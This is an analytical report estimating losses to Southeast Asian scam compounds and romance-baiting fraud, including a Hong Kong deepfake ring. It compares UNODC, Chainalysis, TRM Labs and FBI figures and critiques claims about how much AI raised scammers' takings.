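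In October 2024, Hong Kong police announced the case that most closely matches romance-baiting as compounds practise it. They had raided an industrial unit in the Hung Hom district and arrested 27 people over losses of more than HK$360 million (US$46 million), according to RTHK's *Syndicate used deepfake to defraud through romance* (2024). The group sent men AI-generated photos of attractive women, built relationships with them online and persuaded them to invest in cryptocurrency on a fake platform. When a target asked for a video call, the scammers used deepfake software to change their faces and voices, police said, according to The Record's *Hong Kong police bust fraud ring that used face-swapping tech*. The software was probably useful because most of the group could not have played the women themselves. Of those arrested, 21 were men, according to CTV News' *Deepfake romance scam raked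 in US$46 million from men across Asia*.

The group's methods resembled a compound's. It had a board ranking its most successful scammers, and the top scammer for the previous month had made US$266,000. But it operated from a city industrial building and hired local digital media graduates as technical specialists. RTHK reports that it worked with fraudsters and IT experts overseas but doesn't say where, so the group may have been connected to a compound, but this is unproven. The US$46 million is the group's total takings. Police did not say how much of it came from victims who had been on a deepfaked call, or how many of those victims would have paid anyway.

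Cambodian police have since found AI software used to manipulate images. They let journalists try it after an operation against scam centres in Phnom Penh in September 2026, according to the caption of an Associated Press photograph published with Le's article. This links image manipulation to Cambodian scam centres more directly than the Hong Kong cases do, although it is unclear whether the software could alter a live call.

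## How the losses are estimated and how much is due to AI

Police could give a figure for the Hung Hom group's takings, but nobody has a comparably firm total for the whole industry because scam companies publish no accounts and many victims never go to the police. Researchers estimate losses from what victims report, the number of people working in scams, or the cryptocurrency payments scammers receive.

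### Estimates from victims' reports

UNODC's best-known estimate is that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia between $18 billion and $37 billion in 2023. The total covers 12 countries and territories: China, Hong Kong, Macau, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. For each of them, UNODC used the same formula:

Estimated loss = reported loss × (100 ÷ reporting rate in per cent)

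The reporting rate is the share of fraud that victims report to the authorities. If victims in one country report losses of $1 billion and the rate is 20%, the estimate is $5 billion. At 10%, it is $10 billion. The estimate therefore depends heavily on an assumption about how much fraud goes unreported. UNODC's footnote gives the formula but not the rates. The top of its range is about twice the bottom, and halving every country's reporting rate would produce the same spread.

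The estimate also depends on whether the reporting rate refers to cases or to money. Suppose one of ten victims loses $100,000 and goes to the police, while the other nine lose $1,000 each and tell nobody. The real loss is $109,000, but dividing the reported $100,000 by a 10% reporting rate gives $1 million. People who lose a lot have more reason to go to the police, so a rate that counts cases may make the estimate too high. Romance-baiting could be an exception if the victims who lost most are also the most ashamed.

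The range includes all cyber-enabled fraud against people in these places, wherever the scammers were. UNODC attributes a "predominant proportion" to organised crime groups in Southeast Asia, but gives no percentage. The estimate also leaves out victims in North America, Europe and India, so it does not measure what the compounds earn.

### Estimates from the workforce

The alternative is to start with the people who commit the fraud:

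Annual takings = number of workers × average daily takings per worker × 365

UNODC used information from police in the region to estimate that scam centres in ten Southeast Asian countries take between $27.4 billion and $36.5 billion a year. It warned that both the size of the workforce and the average takings were uncertain. The range equals $75 million to $100 million a day, which 250,000 workers would produce if they each took $300 to $400 a day, although other combinations would give the same totals.

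A United States Institute of Peace study group took its method from an earlier UNODC report, which had found that scams in Cambodia alone might bring in more than $12 billion a year. The group assumed that 500,000 people worldwide each took $350 a day from victims. Over 365 days, that comes to $63.9 billion, which the group called a conservative estimate for 2023.

The same calculation gives $12.8 billion for Cambodia's 100,000 workers, $15.3 billion for Myanmar's 120,000 and $10.9 billion for Laos's 85,000. The group's summary rounds Cambodia's figure down to more than $12.5 billion. It also gives $43.8 billion for the Mekong countries, although the figures for these three add up to only $39.0 billion. The higher total may come from an earlier version of the calculation, since 300,000 workers each taking $400 a day would produce exactly $43.8 billion. The group may also have included workers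 in Thailand and Vietnam. For Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos, $39.0 billion is the safer figure to quote because the group's table supports it.

All of these results are only as reliable as the two numbers used to calculate them. The worldwide headcount depends on a guess about how many online gambling workers switched to scams, and the group applied the same $350 a day to every country from Laos to the United Arab Emirates. At $250 a day, the worldwide total would be $45.6 billion.

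Losses in victims' countries offer a rough check on the $63.9 billion figure. The study group put losses in 2023 at $3.5 billion for Americans and $350 million for Canadians. Adding these to the top of UNODC's range for East and Southeast Asia gives about $41 billion. To reach $63.9 billion, victims elsewhere would have had to lose another $23 billion, or $42 billion if the bottom of UNODC's range is right. This is possible, especially if many American victims did not report their losses, but it makes "conservative" a doubtful description of the figure.

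### Estimates from payments

Chainalysis's method also reduces to a formula:

On-chain estimate = sum of all payments during the year to addresses identified as scammers'

One identified payment can lead investigators to many others. Jacqueline Burns Koven, head of cyber threat intelligence at Chainalysis, gave a US Senate committee an example in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026). Her company traced a ransom paid by a captive in KK Park, a large compound in Myanmar, to a wallet that also held hundreds of millions of dollars in scam proceeds. Every payment into such a wallet can then count towards the estimated total.

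By January 2026, Chainalysis had identified at least $14 billion in scam payments made in 2025 and expected the total to pass $17 billion. Its totals rise because it keeps discovering scammers' addresses after a year ends and adds the payments they received that year. Its total for 2024 grew from $9.9 billion to $12 billion, according to Investment Executive (2026). The same 21% increase would turn $14 billion into $17 billion.

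Some revisions come from counting new groups. Chainalysis nearly doubled its 2023 total for all illicit cryptocurrency activity, from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) attributes much of the increase to such additions, including vendors on Huione, a Cambodian-run marketplace for money laundering and scam services. Growth rates are therefore reliable only if they compare estimates made equally long after the years they cover. Both the first estimates and the later ones show scam payments rising by about 40% between 2024 and 2025. Comparing the first estimate for 2025 with the revised one for 2024 would give only 17%.

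The on-chain total excludes bank transfers from victims unless the money later reached an identified address as cryptocurrency. But it includes scams unrelated to compounds. Payments to scammers can also exceed victims' losses, because scammers let victims withdraw small amounts early on.

Chainalysis has some evidence that many of the scammers are in Asia. Since about 2022, payments to romance-baiting scams have dropped noticeably during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday, even after the company adjusted for trends and seasons. This suggests that people who observe the holiday play a large part in these scams. The drop doesn't show what share of the money goes to Southeast Asia, and some of it may come from victims or money launderers observing the holiday.

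TRM Labs' *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* gives a much higher figure, roughly $35 billion sent to fraud schemes in 2025. TRM Labs, a competitor of Chainalysis, uses a similar method. According to its *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026), it adds up transfers on five blockchains to addresses it has attributed to illicit groups. It leaves out later laundering of the money and the proceeds of crimes in which the victim paid in ordinary currency and the criminals later converted it to cryptocurrency. TRM Labs expects its totals to rise.

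None of this explains why TRM's figure is more than twice Chainalysis's, since the exclusions would make TRM's total smaller. The companies may have identified different addresses, defined fraud differently, or differed in how well they removed transfers between wallets belonging to the same scammer. The total evidently depends on the company's methods, even though the ledger is public.

FBI figures suggest that Chainalysis's number is too low. People who complained to the FBI, mostly Americans, reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). That is about half of the $14 billion that Chainalysis had identified for all cryptocurrency scams worldwide. Americans are common targets, but they seem unlikely to suffer half of all losses, particularly since many American victims never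 file a complaint. The FBI says that organised criminals in Southeast Asia run most of these investment scams, using trafficked workers.

### Whether losses tripled

In July 2026, UNODC estimated that online scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in 2025. AFP's *Asia-Pacific cyberscam victims lost up to US$114 billion last year* (2026) reported that losses had at least tripled since 2023. The upper estimate for 2025 is 3.1 times the upper estimate for 2023, and the lower estimate is 4.9 times the earlier lower estimate. But the lower estimate for 2025 is only 2.4 times the upper estimate for 2023, so losses may have less than tripled.

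The two estimates also cover different areas, because the 2023 one did not include Australia or New Zealand. This probably explains only a small part of the rise. The two countries would have had to lose $51 billion in 2025, or about $1,500 for every resident, to account for even the smallest gap between the ranges. The largest reported losses in the region were in China, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026), whose title gives the losses in Singapore dollars.

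A change in the assumed reporting rates could affect the estimate much more. If UNODC lowered a country's rate from 20% to 10%, its estimate for that country would double even if actual losses stayed the same. Neither AFP nor McPherson, who covered the report for Reuters, gives the rates or the formula for 2025. Victims may also have become more willing to report fraud, and police may have become better at recording it. Either change would raise the estimate unless UNODC raised the assumed reporting rate to match.

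The payment data show a much smaller increase. According to Burns Koven, scammers received more than $12 billion in cryptocurrency in each of the past five years. If the total for 2025 is about $17 billion, it has grown by at most about 40% since 2023. Bank transfers could have grown faster, and Chainalysis's figures cover the whole world, while UNODC's cover one region. Still, romance-baiting companies usually collect their money in Tether, so a tripling of their takings should be more visible in the payment data. Losses have probably risen substantially since 2023, but the evidence for a tripling is weak.

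The main estimates differ in almost every respect:

| Source | Amount | Year | Whose losses | Which scams | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNODC | $18–37 billion | 2023 | Victims in 12 Asian countries and territories | All cyber-enabled fraud | Reported losses, adjusted for the reporting rate |
| UNODC | $27.4–36.5 billion | Annual, published 2024 | Victims anywhere | Fraud from scam centres in ten Southeast Asian countries | Workers × takings |
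| United States Institute of Peace | $63.9 billion | 2023 | Victims worldwide | Romance-baiting | Workers × takings |
| Burns Koven, for Chainalysis | $14 billion, projected to pass $17 billion | 2025 | Victims worldwide | Scams paid in cryptocurrency | Payments to identified addresses |
| TRM Labs | About $35 billion | 2025 | Victims worldwide | Fraud paid in cryptocurrency | Payments to identified addresses |
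| FBI, in Help Net Security | $7.2 billion | 2025 | People who complained to the FBI | Cryptocurrency investment scams | Reported losses, unadjusted |
| UNODC, in AFP | $88.3–114.1 billion | 2025 | Victims in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand | Online scams, mostly investment fraud | Formula not given in press coverage |

These amounts cannot be added together because they overlap. If a South Korean sent $50,000 in Tether to a Cambodian compound in 2025, the UNODC, Chainalysis and TRM estimates for that year could all include that money, and adding them would then count it three times.

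### Scams that buy from AI vendors

None of these totals separates fraud that used AI from fraud that did not. Chainalysis tried to compare the two by identifying scams whose addresses had sent money to Chinese vendors of deepfake tools and language models. Burns Koven reported that scams with such payments took an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for the others. Their median daily revenue was $4,838, compared with $518, and they received 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89. She concluded that AI was helping scammers handle more victims at once and making the larger scams more persuasive.

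That may be true, but the comparison can't establish it, because large operations can afford more tools of every kind. Suppose that large scams take $4 million each and small ones $500,000, whether or not they use AI. If 80% of AI buyers are large but only 6% of non-buyers are, buyers will average $3.3 million and non-buyers $710,000. That gap is almost as large as the one Chainalysis found.

Chainalysis's results for other tools make this explanation more likely. Scams that bought phishing kits, which are ready-made fake websites and messages for stealing people's details, were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. Buying a batch of accounts is very unlikely to multiply a scammer's income by 238, so these ratios must largely reflect which scammers buy the tools. The much smaller ratio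 for AI could easily have the same cause.

The size of the payments also gives little evidence that AI made the scams more persuasive. Dividing daily revenue by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for the scams that paid for AI and $133 for the others. This comparison is rough because the revenue figures are medians and the transfer figures are averages. It suggests that the scams that paid for AI mostly received more payments, not bigger ones, which could also result from having more staff.

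The way Chainalysis finds scams may widen the gap further. When the company has identified only some of a scam's addresses, it sees less of the revenue and is less likely to spot a payment to an AI vendor, so the scam looks both smaller and less likely to use AI.

Another flaw biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Burns Koven acknowledged that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which Chainalysis can't see. All the insiders in Gressel and colleagues' later interviews used ChatGPT, which a company can pay for by card. The group without visible AI payments therefore probably includes many AI users. If AI raises takings, this would make the measured difference between the groups too small.

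A better test would follow the same scams over time. Chainalysis could measure how each scam's takings changed after its first payment to an AI vendor, then compare that with the change over the same period at similar-sized scams that made no such payment. This would control for permanent differences between large and small operations, but it would not be conclusive, since an operation might buy AI tools at the same time as it hires more workers.

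Some accounts omit these caveats. INTERPOL (2026) lists as a key finding that AI-enhanced fraud is "4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods". The number matches Chainalysis's ratio and may well come from it. If so, INTERPOL has presented a correlation as a general fact about AI, and revenue as profit, although Chainalysis did not subtract what the scammers spent on wages, software or protection.

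### How much of the loss AI caused

The FBI's figures for 2025 come closest to an official total for AI-related losses. Help Net Security reports that the bureau linked more than 22,000 complaints to AI, with losses of nearly $893 million. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of this, about 7% of the $8.6 billion that people reported losing to such scams.

FBI analysts counted a complaint as AI-related only if the person filing it mentioned AI, according to PPC Land. The bureau says the gap between $632 million and $8.6 billion shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Many probably don't, since a victim can't easily tell that ChatGPT translated a message. But the gap would also exist if most of the scams had used no AI, so the gap alone does not show that victims overlooked it. The count may also include complaints in which AI was only part of the sales pitch,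 such as those about fake investments that promised AI trading.

To measure the losses that AI caused, researchers would need to know how much the same scammers would have taken without it, which even a perfect count of scams that used AI would not show. If AI raised their takings by 10%, it would be responsible for about 9% of the total. If it doubled them, it would be responsible for half. If AI accounted for all of Chainalysis's ratio of 4.5, it would be responsible for 78% of the takings of the scams that bought it. If two scam companies would have targeted the same people, one's gain may also come at the other's expense, and total losses would then rise by less.

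None of the organisations behind these estimates has isolated the losses caused by AI. Scammers were already receiving more than $12 billion a year in cryptocurrency in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which suggests that the industry did not need language models to become very large. If the 2025 total is about $17 billion, the increase since then is at most $5 billion. If AI caused all of that increase, it would account for no more than 29% of the 2025 total. The true share could be higher, because without AI, police raids and public warnings might have reduced the scammers' takings.

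Chainalysis attributes roughly $2 billion of the cryptocurrency stolen in 2025 to North Korean hackers, about one-seventh as much as the scam payments it had identified for that year. TRM Labs put losses from all cryptocurrency hacks that year at $2.87 billion, including $1.46 billion from a single breach at the exchange Bybit. Losses from hacks are usually easier to total because an exchange notices when its funds disappear, while a victim of romance-baiting may never tell anyone. Neither the North Korean total nor the scam total measures harm caused by AI, because both include everything the criminals took, whatever tools they used.
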